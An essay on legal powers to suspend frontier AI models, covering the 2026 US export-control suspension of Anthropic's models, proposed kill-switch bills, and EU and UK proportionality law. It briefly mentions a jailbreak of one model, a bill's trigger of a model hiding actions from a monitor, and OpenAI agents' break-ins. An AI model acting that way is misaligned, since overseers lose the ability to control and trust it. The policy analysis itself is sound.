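The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic says the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

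David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a different reason, which an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, a condition Anthropic could not have met by repairing its model.

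Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) explains that the company thought recalling a product over such a finding would set a standard no developer could meet. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay published days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed "unacceptable risks", but he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

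Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger, because the government did not publish its evidence. But giving GPT-5.5 the same task and comparing the results would have easily settled part of the dispute. If the two models did equally well, suspending only Anthropic's did little to protect anyone.

Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, reports that access to Mythos returned in stages, starting with a small group of approved cyber defenders. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks in all, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

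### Whether export law allowed it

The department did not name its legal basis either. Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) both point to a 2018 export-control law as the probable basis. Under that law's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public comment. Officials had often used them to stop sales of chip technology to China, but had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

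Export control law fits a chatbot awkwardly. A model's weights are clearly technology, but customers who use the model online never receive them. A control on the weights would therefore have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could have repaired the safeguards. Answers that help someone attack a network might also count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but not the whole model unless Anthropic's filters did not work. On the broadest reading, any foreign use of the model is an export. Rozenshtein doubts this reading because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. That is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

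Anthropic would have had trouble raising these doubts in court. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. A company can argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but it cannot ask a judge to decide whether the department's reasons were sound.

Loveless, an export lawyer, nevertheless finds the government's case persuasive. If a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical evidence later. This is a good defence of an order that lasts a few days, but a weaker defence of a secret order with no published end date, because the argument about the evidence may never take place.

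The order also affected people outside the company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. So a rule about foreigners could lead to identity checks for all chatbot users.

### The Pentagon dispute and GPT-5.6

Critics suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

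In that contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but the company would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, which let it keep Claude out of military systems and the work of defence contractors. Anthropic challenged both designations.

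Anthropic won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and she permanently blocked the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its own restrictions into Claude, so a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety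 limits into its product. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged this ruling too.

Both cases concern what the government and its contractors buy, so they do not settle whether officials may take a model away from the public. But the appeals court also rejected Anthropic's due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and had given it a chance to respond. A court would probably accept the same sequence for an emergency order. The June letter would be harder to defend if, as Anthropic complained, officials did not disclose their concerns.

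Two weeks after the letter, the government got OpenAI to limit a release without issuing an order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now runs a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In August officials reportedly finished the framework that the June executive order required, but they did not publish it.

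Reddy thinks such a framework tends to become compulsory even without threats. The test is classified, so a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. Taking part may also bring a competitive advantage, because the government helps choose the trusted partners.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It mainly objects to the secrecy. Officials could, for instance, let one party's national committee have a new model before an election and exclude the other's, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, because a company that agrees to it has nothing to appeal.

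### When officials may act before a hearing

American courts have long let officials act before a hearing if delay could harm the public. In 1948 federal food and drug officials decided that a booklet sold with Nutrilite, a food supplement, made misleading health claims, and they began seizing the product in eleven places. The distributor wanted a hearing first, but in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to hold one, because it still had to prove its case in court before condemning the goods. The Court accepted that a mistaken seizure could badly damage a business. Justice Robert Jackson dissented because he thought officials should not be able to ruin a company with many simultaneous lawsuits before it could defend itself.

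*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the AI proposals. Federal law required inspectors to halt a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because it defined the danger fairly objectively and let the mine's owner request temporary relief and get a decision within five days. The Court said the procedure was not unconstitutional just because inspectors would sometimes be wrong. These rulings fit the *Mathews* factors, since an urgent danger strengthens the government's interest and a quick hearing afterwards limits the harm from a mistake.

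The deadline for a hearing varies. In 1988 the Court let regulators suspend an indicted bank president for up to 90 days before deciding his case, partly because a grand jury had already found probable cause, which meant someone other than the regulator had examined the evidence. A report from an independent tester could serve the same purpose in an AI case. A developer could still demand a faster decision than the banker got if a court treated the order as a prior restraint on speech.

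### Four ways to stop a model

Congress has several designs to choose from. The table compares the June letter with section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (House text), the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Anthropic's draft bill.

| Design | Who decides | Required finding | Notice | Duration | Burden of proof | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | Commerce Department | Not published | An informal request came first | No published end date; nearly three weeks in practice | None published | Very limited under export law | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations of export law |
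| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | On the Secretary, at a department hearing | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request; court review after a final order | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A judge decides first | Not reported |
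| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing | None required | No limit | None specified | Department's answer within five days of a petition; appeals court | Up to $20 million a day |

Section 8 of the bill leaves the final decision to a politician, the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. The Secretary's formal finding must include a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, and the bill does not require the department to publish any. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish them. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publication.

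Section 8 would have outlawed much of what happened in June. No federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue at once to block an attempt. But officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to American technology. To cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI, Congress would have to make officials disclose them.

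The Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order only after an incident has happened, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. It is enough that a model hid one of its actions from a monitoring system or pursued a goal that nobody intended. The power is therefore narrower in one respect and broader in another than the one described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), which is a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The order must be proportionate, so a minor incident would not justify a full shutdown.

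The same bill would let the Secretary order a company to suspend a single user the Secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The company could appeal, but the user could not. An official could use this power against a critic, so Congress should either remove it or give users a way to object.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts the government could use such a law fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. He is probably right about attacks that take minutes. But the trouble at OpenAI lasted from May to July, so an order could have interrupted it if officials had known about it and the law had covered it.

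### A disputed flaw, day by day

On day 0, an independent tester concludes that a popular model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because a simple trick makes it write code that shuts down hospital networks. The developer disagrees, saying the tester's simulated hospital lacked ordinary defences. An experiment on realistic networks will settle the question on day 10.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the tester is right, there is a 1% chance each day that someone will use the model for an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 million for each day the model stays available. If the tester is wrong, each day of suspension costs the developer and its customers $20 million.

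With a letter like June's, officials can have the model offline on day 0, so almost nobody is exposed if the tester is right. If the tester is wrong, the developer will have good evidence on day 10 but no hearing at which to present it. A 20-day suspension, about as long as the one in June, would cost $400 million, half of it after the experiment had cleared the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the tester must refer the risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Suppose the referral takes until day 3 and the Secretary immediately issues a provisional order without notice. If the tester is right, the three days of exposure have an expected cost of $300 million.

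If the tester is wrong, the developer asks for a hearing on day 4 and adds the new results on day 10. A fair-minded Secretary would then cancel the order, after seven days and a loss of $140 million. A stubborn one could wait until day 34 to rule against the developer and issue a final order. The developer could not ask a court to review the evidence until then, after 31 days and a loss of $620 million. The entire June suspension would have fitted within those 31 days. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, a court could review it only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

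The Secretary could also fail to issue an emergency order when one is needed. The bill permits such orders but never requires them, so a Secretary who wanted to protect the developer could ignore the tester, and nobody could force the Secretary to act.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluator has 72 hours to report, so the Commerce Department hears on day 3. The department goes to a judge on day 4, and the judge rules on day 6 after hearing both sides. If the evaluator's finding is right and the judge suspends the model, the six days of exposure have an expected cost of $600 million. But on day 6 the judge has only one disputed test as evidence and might well refuse. If the government returned with the new results and won on day 11, the expected cost would rise to $1.1 billion. If the finding is wrong, a refusal costs nothing, but a mistaken suspension would cost $80 million by day 10,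 when the developer could ask the judge to reconsider.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can do nothing on day 0 or day 10, because the flaw appeared in structured testing. The government could issue an order only after an incident outside the laboratory, which for a harmful attack generally means at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If the tester is wrong, this limit protects the developer from a mistaken order. If the tester is right, the model stays available unless the developer withdraws it, and the expected cost passes $1 billion on day 10.

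Until day 10 nobody knows who is right, so officials have to decide how much doubt to accept. On these figures, suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the tester is right is greater than one in six, the break-even point at which one-sixth of $100 million equals five-sixths of $20 million. That threshold is low, so the case for acting first is strong. After day 10, the case for keeping the model offline depends almost entirely on the new results.

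Congress could get most of the benefit of a quick order with much less of the risk by making the order expire after seven days unless a judge extends it. Under a similar rule in American surveillance law, the Attorney General can start spying on a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency but must apply to a judge within seven days. In the hospital case, an order issued on day 3 would come before a judge on day 10, along with the results of the experiment. If the tester was wrong, the mistake would cost at most $140 million. An automatic expiry is also a fixed limit, because officials cannot extend the order themselves.

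### Whether judges can keep up

Federal judges often decide urgent requests within hours. If a judge blocks something without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it once. Murray Gurfein, the first judge to hear the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, had just joined the bench. He heard some of the evidence in a closed hearing and ruled against the government four days after it sued.

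Even without time to learn how a jailbreak works, a judge can ask whether anyone has repeated the result, whether rival models do the same thing, and whether the developer could block one function and leave the rest of the model running. In June, a judge could have ordered the comparison with GPT-5.5 and had the results the next morning. Congress could make such questions easier to answer by requiring the government to file the test records with its application. It could also give judges a list of technical experts with security clearances. Since 2015, the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside advisers, including technical experts.

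Judges' deference to officials is a bigger problem than speed. In the supply-chain case, the appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of Claude. Yet Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's copy of Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judges who give officials that much benefit of the doubt would approve most emergency orders, whether they reviewed them before or after they were issued.

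Congress can reduce this deference by statute. Under section 8, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" at a hearing, but may choose the hearing officer who presides. A judge may then overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Congress could instead tell the judge to decide afresh, at least after the first week, whether the risk is more likely than not to be as serious as the Secretary claims.

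### Renewals without end

The Secretary can renew a final order under section 8 as often as new findings support it. American experience suggests that officials rarely let such powers lapse. They risk more blame for ending a restriction too early than for keeping it too long, as officials do at the FDA. For example, under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it for more than four decades.

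Some temporary orders deserve to become permanent. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2025. Elected legislators voted on each extension, and they could do the same for orders to stop AI models. The Center for American Progress goes further and suggests that Congress might be able to override an order.

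The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against endless renewal. The Secretary must base each renewal on current facts and publish it, subject to redactions, and the developer can challenge it in court. The Secretary must also cancel an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must answer a developer's request for cancellation within 14 days. But frontier models go out of date within months. A provisional order followed by a final order renewed once could keep a model off the market for up to 225 days, by which time the developer might have little reason to continue a challenge.

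Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Developers often use one model to produce training material for the next, so an order about one dangerous flaw could stop a successor that does not have it. The developer would have to persuade the Secretary to exempt the new model, or retrain it without the suspended model's outputs.

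## Proportionality in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A developer challenging an emergency order in the United States would argue mainly that officials lacked the power to issue it or didn't follow the right procedure. In Europe, it could also argue that the order was disproportionate. The European Union and the United Kingdom both restrain officials mainly through this structured proportionality test, but EU judges can use it to strike down a law, while British judges have to accept a clear Act of Parliament.

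### Who decides in Brussels

The AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that arrangement. The Commission works through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. Any reference to the AI Office means the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies based outside the Union, including American laboratories, if they put a model on the EU market.

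A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, roughly a danger that could spread across the Union. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but it cannot issue orders itself. Legally, the decision belongs to the Commission. National governments nominate the Commission's 27 members and the European Parliament approves them. The Parliament can also remove them all together by a two-thirds vote.

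This comes close to having specialists measure a risk and accountable politicians decide how much of it to accept. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it may have reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient or strict with an American developer.

### From a question to a recall

The European Commission has five powers over model providers under *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* (Commission's text as of 27 July 2026). The July amendments did not change these articles.

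| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require the provider to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
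| Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal of any request above |

Oddly, Article 93 sets the loosest condition for the most drastic measure. The Commission needs a worrying evaluation before it can make a developer reduce a systemic risk, but the article does not expressly require one before a withdrawal. A court would probably reject as disproportionate a withdrawal based on weaker evidence than a milder measure needs, but it would still be better to write the condition into the Act.

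Article 93 also uses the word "requests", and a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, including €8 billion from selling one model in the EU, the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, or about eight weeks of that model's EU sales. A company that cared only about money might pay and keep selling. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing, but Article 101 mentions daily penalties only in passing and does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them on model providers.

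The Commission has more detailed powers over AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. Under the July amendments, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €5.5 million for the company in the example. Its officials can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the Commission suspects a breach. But the judge may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

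So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other set, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers whom the Commission did not name.

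The break-ins by OpenAI's agents made the Commission sound tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No fine or withdrawal appears to have followed by early December.

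Informal dialogue costs less than a legal dispute, and officials probably learn more from it. But like the American request that delayed GPT-5.6, it leaves the company with no decision to challenge. The Act partly remedies this by allowing the Commission to make a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk binding through a formal decision, which a court can review.

### Hearings, secrets and the essence of a right

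Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. For other measures, a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, refers to the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, officials must give the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency, they can act before hearing the company, but they must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

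Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. Model weights would still be safer on the developer's own computers.

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have the most freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. They can annul a withdrawal but cannot replace it with their own decision. On complex technical questions they look for a manifest error, but they also check that the evidence is accurate, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion.

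EU lawmakers could change all of these procedures by amending the Act, but they cannot amend the Charter of Fundamental Rights in this way, because it has the same legal rank as the EU's treaties. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any restriction of a right must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be a necessary and proportionate way to serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights.

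The essence of a right is the closest thing EU law has to a general fixed limit, though a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, permit no restriction at all. Koen Lenaerts, president of the Court of Justice, argued in a 2019 article that a measure that compromises the essence is unlawful, however strong the reasons for it. Other lawyers think the essence is whatever remains after a proper proportionality test. If so, it adds nothing to the test, because officials with a strong enough reason could restrict any part of the right.

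In 2014 the Court annulled a law that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. It ruled that the law was disproportionate but did not find a breach of the essence of privacy, because the companies did not store the content of the communications. In 2015, in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, the Court struck down a decision that let Facebook send his data to the United States. It held that a law giving officials general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of privacy, and that a law giving people no way to go to court over their data violates the essence of the right to a remedy.

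An AI regulator therefore could not obtain general access to everyone's chatbot conversations, however many attacks it hoped to prevent. The rule protecting the essence of a right gives much weaker protection to a company that wants to sell a model. In 2013 the Court let Austria require a pay-television company to share short extracts of football matches with a competitor for almost nothing, because the company could still run its business and charge for its broadcasts.

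Lawmakers sometimes apply Article 52(1) to their own work. The July amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or produce child abuse material. Recital 14 explains why the bans are proportionate. For example, the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and under both bans developers of general image tools need only take reasonable precautions. But the recital gives no reasons for its claim that the bans respect the essence of free expression and business freedom. The claim is probably correct, since people remain free to make other images, but lawmakers will rarely find that their own bill violates the essence of a right.

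### How much an EU agency may decide

The Commission could hand some of these decisions to an expert agency, but EU law limits how much discretion such an agency may have. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community charged steelmakers a levy to keep scrap iron affordable, and its executive let two private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The court held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks that judges can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility from the institution to which the treaty had given it.

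Read strictly, the Meroni doctrine would rule out nearly any European agency with power to stop a model. The Court relaxed it in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). EU lawmakers had let ESMA ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, if the practice threatened financial markets. The United Kingdom, then a member, argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion that Meroni forbids. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only against a threat that crossed borders and that national authorities had not dealt with, and it had to consult other bodies. Its bans also expired after three months unless it renewed them. Judges could check whether ESMA had met these conditions, though ESMA still needed judgement to decide whether a threat existed.

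The powers in Article 93 would be hard to transfer to an agency under *Meroni*, because the phrase "necessary and appropriate" gives a judge little to check. The AI Office avoids most of this problem because it is part of the Commission, which gets its powers from the treaties. *Meroni* concerns which institution is accountable for a decision, which is a different question from who controls American officials, the issue in *Slaughter*.

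The doctrine could still matter when the Commission relies on outsiders. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the July amendments, it must also have licensed testing bodies test certain high-risk products, and it can withdraw the task immediately from a body that does it badly. If the Commission simply adopted an outside expert's verdict, a developer could argue that the expert had made the decision. Developers also pay the testing bodies directly, which creates some of the risk that researchers measured among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

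### Britain, where Parliament has the last word

Britain has no equivalent of the Charter. Parliament can override any right by passing a sufficiently clear Act, and no court can strike the Act down, but judges insist that the wording be clear. In a 1999 case about prisoners who wanted to speak to journalists, Lord Hoffmann said that general or ambiguous words cannot override fundamental rights, because legislators may not have noticed what the words implied. Parliament has to confront what it is doing and take political responsibility for it. An Act that let an AI regulator "take any necessary step" would therefore probably not let it read engineers' private letters.

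The Human Rights Act 1998 brings most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights into UK law. Public authorities must respect these rights unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice, so a regulator that interferes with property or expression must act proportionately. Courts must also interpret legislation in line with these rights as far as possible. If they cannot, the higher courts may declare the law incompatible, but it remains in force.

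In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, made such a declaration about a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The declaration did not free the detainees or bind Parliament, but Parliament chose to comply and replaced the law the following March.

An ordinary Act can still set fixed limits on ministers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations, but these may not amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or impose military service. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Parliament could repeal these limits, but ministers have no power to ignore them, even if they think an emergency justifies it.

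Britain's AI Security Institute has no compulsory powers that proportionality could limit. Developers work with it voluntarily, and regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The Labour government promised binding rules for frontier models in its manifesto. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the committee that the government had described the scope of its AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

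The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published its report on 14 September 2026. It recommended an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single independent regulator. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that some systems might need approval before release. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the committee wants to prohibit subliminal techniques, some uses of biometric data and, in some form, the development of artificial superintelligence. A public consultation would settle the details.

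Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the regulator could test new systems and withdraw risky ones. Like R Street Institute, these lawyers doubt that one body could know enough about every industry that uses AI. At least 13 existing regulators deal with AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that existing regulators had told the committee in February that they needed closer cooperation and more money. None of them currently has the power to stop a frontier model.

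The government was due to reply by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam and her colleagues described the reply as still expected, and the government appears not to have published one by early December.

The committee mainly sees human rights as a reason to regulate AI companies, but the same rights would restrain its proposed regulator, which would be a public authority. They would also help protect companies under the British version of ControlAI's proposal, which would make the AI Security Institute the licensing regulator and, like the American version, does not mention a hearing or appeal. British judges would normally require a fair hearing even if the law did not mention one. As early as 1863, a court awarded damages to a builder under such a statute after a local board demolished his half-finished house without hearing him.

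### Withdrawing a model after disputed tests

Suppose independent experts find that a popular model can shut down a simulated power grid in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer repeats the test with the defences that grid operators are supposed to use, and the model succeeds in 1 of 40. The experts answer that many operators leave those defences switched off. Officials want to take the model off the market.

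In the EU, the Commission would normally give the developer ten working days to respond. The developer could then challenge the withdrawal at each step of the proportionality test. It might argue that the measure is unsuitable because an attacker outside Europe could still use the model against a European grid. This argument would probably fail, since a measure can be suitable without solving the whole problem. The argument would be stronger if the weights were already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

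The developer has a better argument on necessity. If it can show that a filter blocks the attacks, or that only verified security companies need the dangerous functions, the Commission should restrict the model but leave it on sale. To take it off sale, the Commission would need evidence that these milder measures do not work.

The dispute about the tests would matter most when judges weigh the danger against the loss. Judges faced a similar dispute after the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, in 1998. Officials feared that it would produce resistant bacteria in people, but the EU's own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the authorities could act before anyone had proved the risk, though not on mere conjecture, and that they could reject their experts' advice if they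 gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court noted that experts have scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, which is close to Estlund's point about experts and bosses.

Twelve successes in 40 attempts are more than conjecture. But the Commission would have to explain why it relied on that test and not on the developer's, preferably with evidence of how many real operators leave their defences off. It could also repeat both tests in its own environment and run them on rival models. If it did this properly, a court would probably uphold the withdrawal. The developer could not successfully argue that the withdrawal violated the essence of its freedom to conduct a business, because it could still sell its other models.

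A developer with a good case might still win too late, because a full judgment often takes more than a year and the model may be obsolete by then. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the withdrawal of the model, and a judge will usually suspend it only to prevent serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales rarely qualify, because money can compensate for them. The EU could make withdrawals expire after three months, as ESMA's measures do, so that the Commission has to look at the evidence again. If the Commission still refused to change its mind, only a faster court could correct it.

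In Britain today, the AI Security Institute could run both tests if the developer agreed, but it could not order a withdrawal. Ministers could consider emergency regulations, but they would have to show that an emergency was happening or about to happen, and a disputed simulation would hardly be enough.

If Parliament created the committee's regulator, the developer could rely on the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The Treasury had shut the bank out of Britain's financial markets in 2009 because of Iran's nuclear programme. The court held by six votes to three that the Treasury should have heard the bank first, and by five to four that it had no good reason to single the bank out when other Iranian banks posed the same risk. The developer could likewise object to an order against its model alone if rival models shut down the simulated grid just as often. The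 ruling came almost four years after the Treasury's order, which shows how slow British courts can be.

Parliament could remove most of this protection by requiring the regulator to withdraw every model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts on a specified test. The regulator would then have no discretion, and a court that thought the rule disproportionate could only declare it incompatible with the Convention. If the EU passed the same rule, the developer could ask the Court of Justice to annul it, as the Court did with the law on storing communications records.
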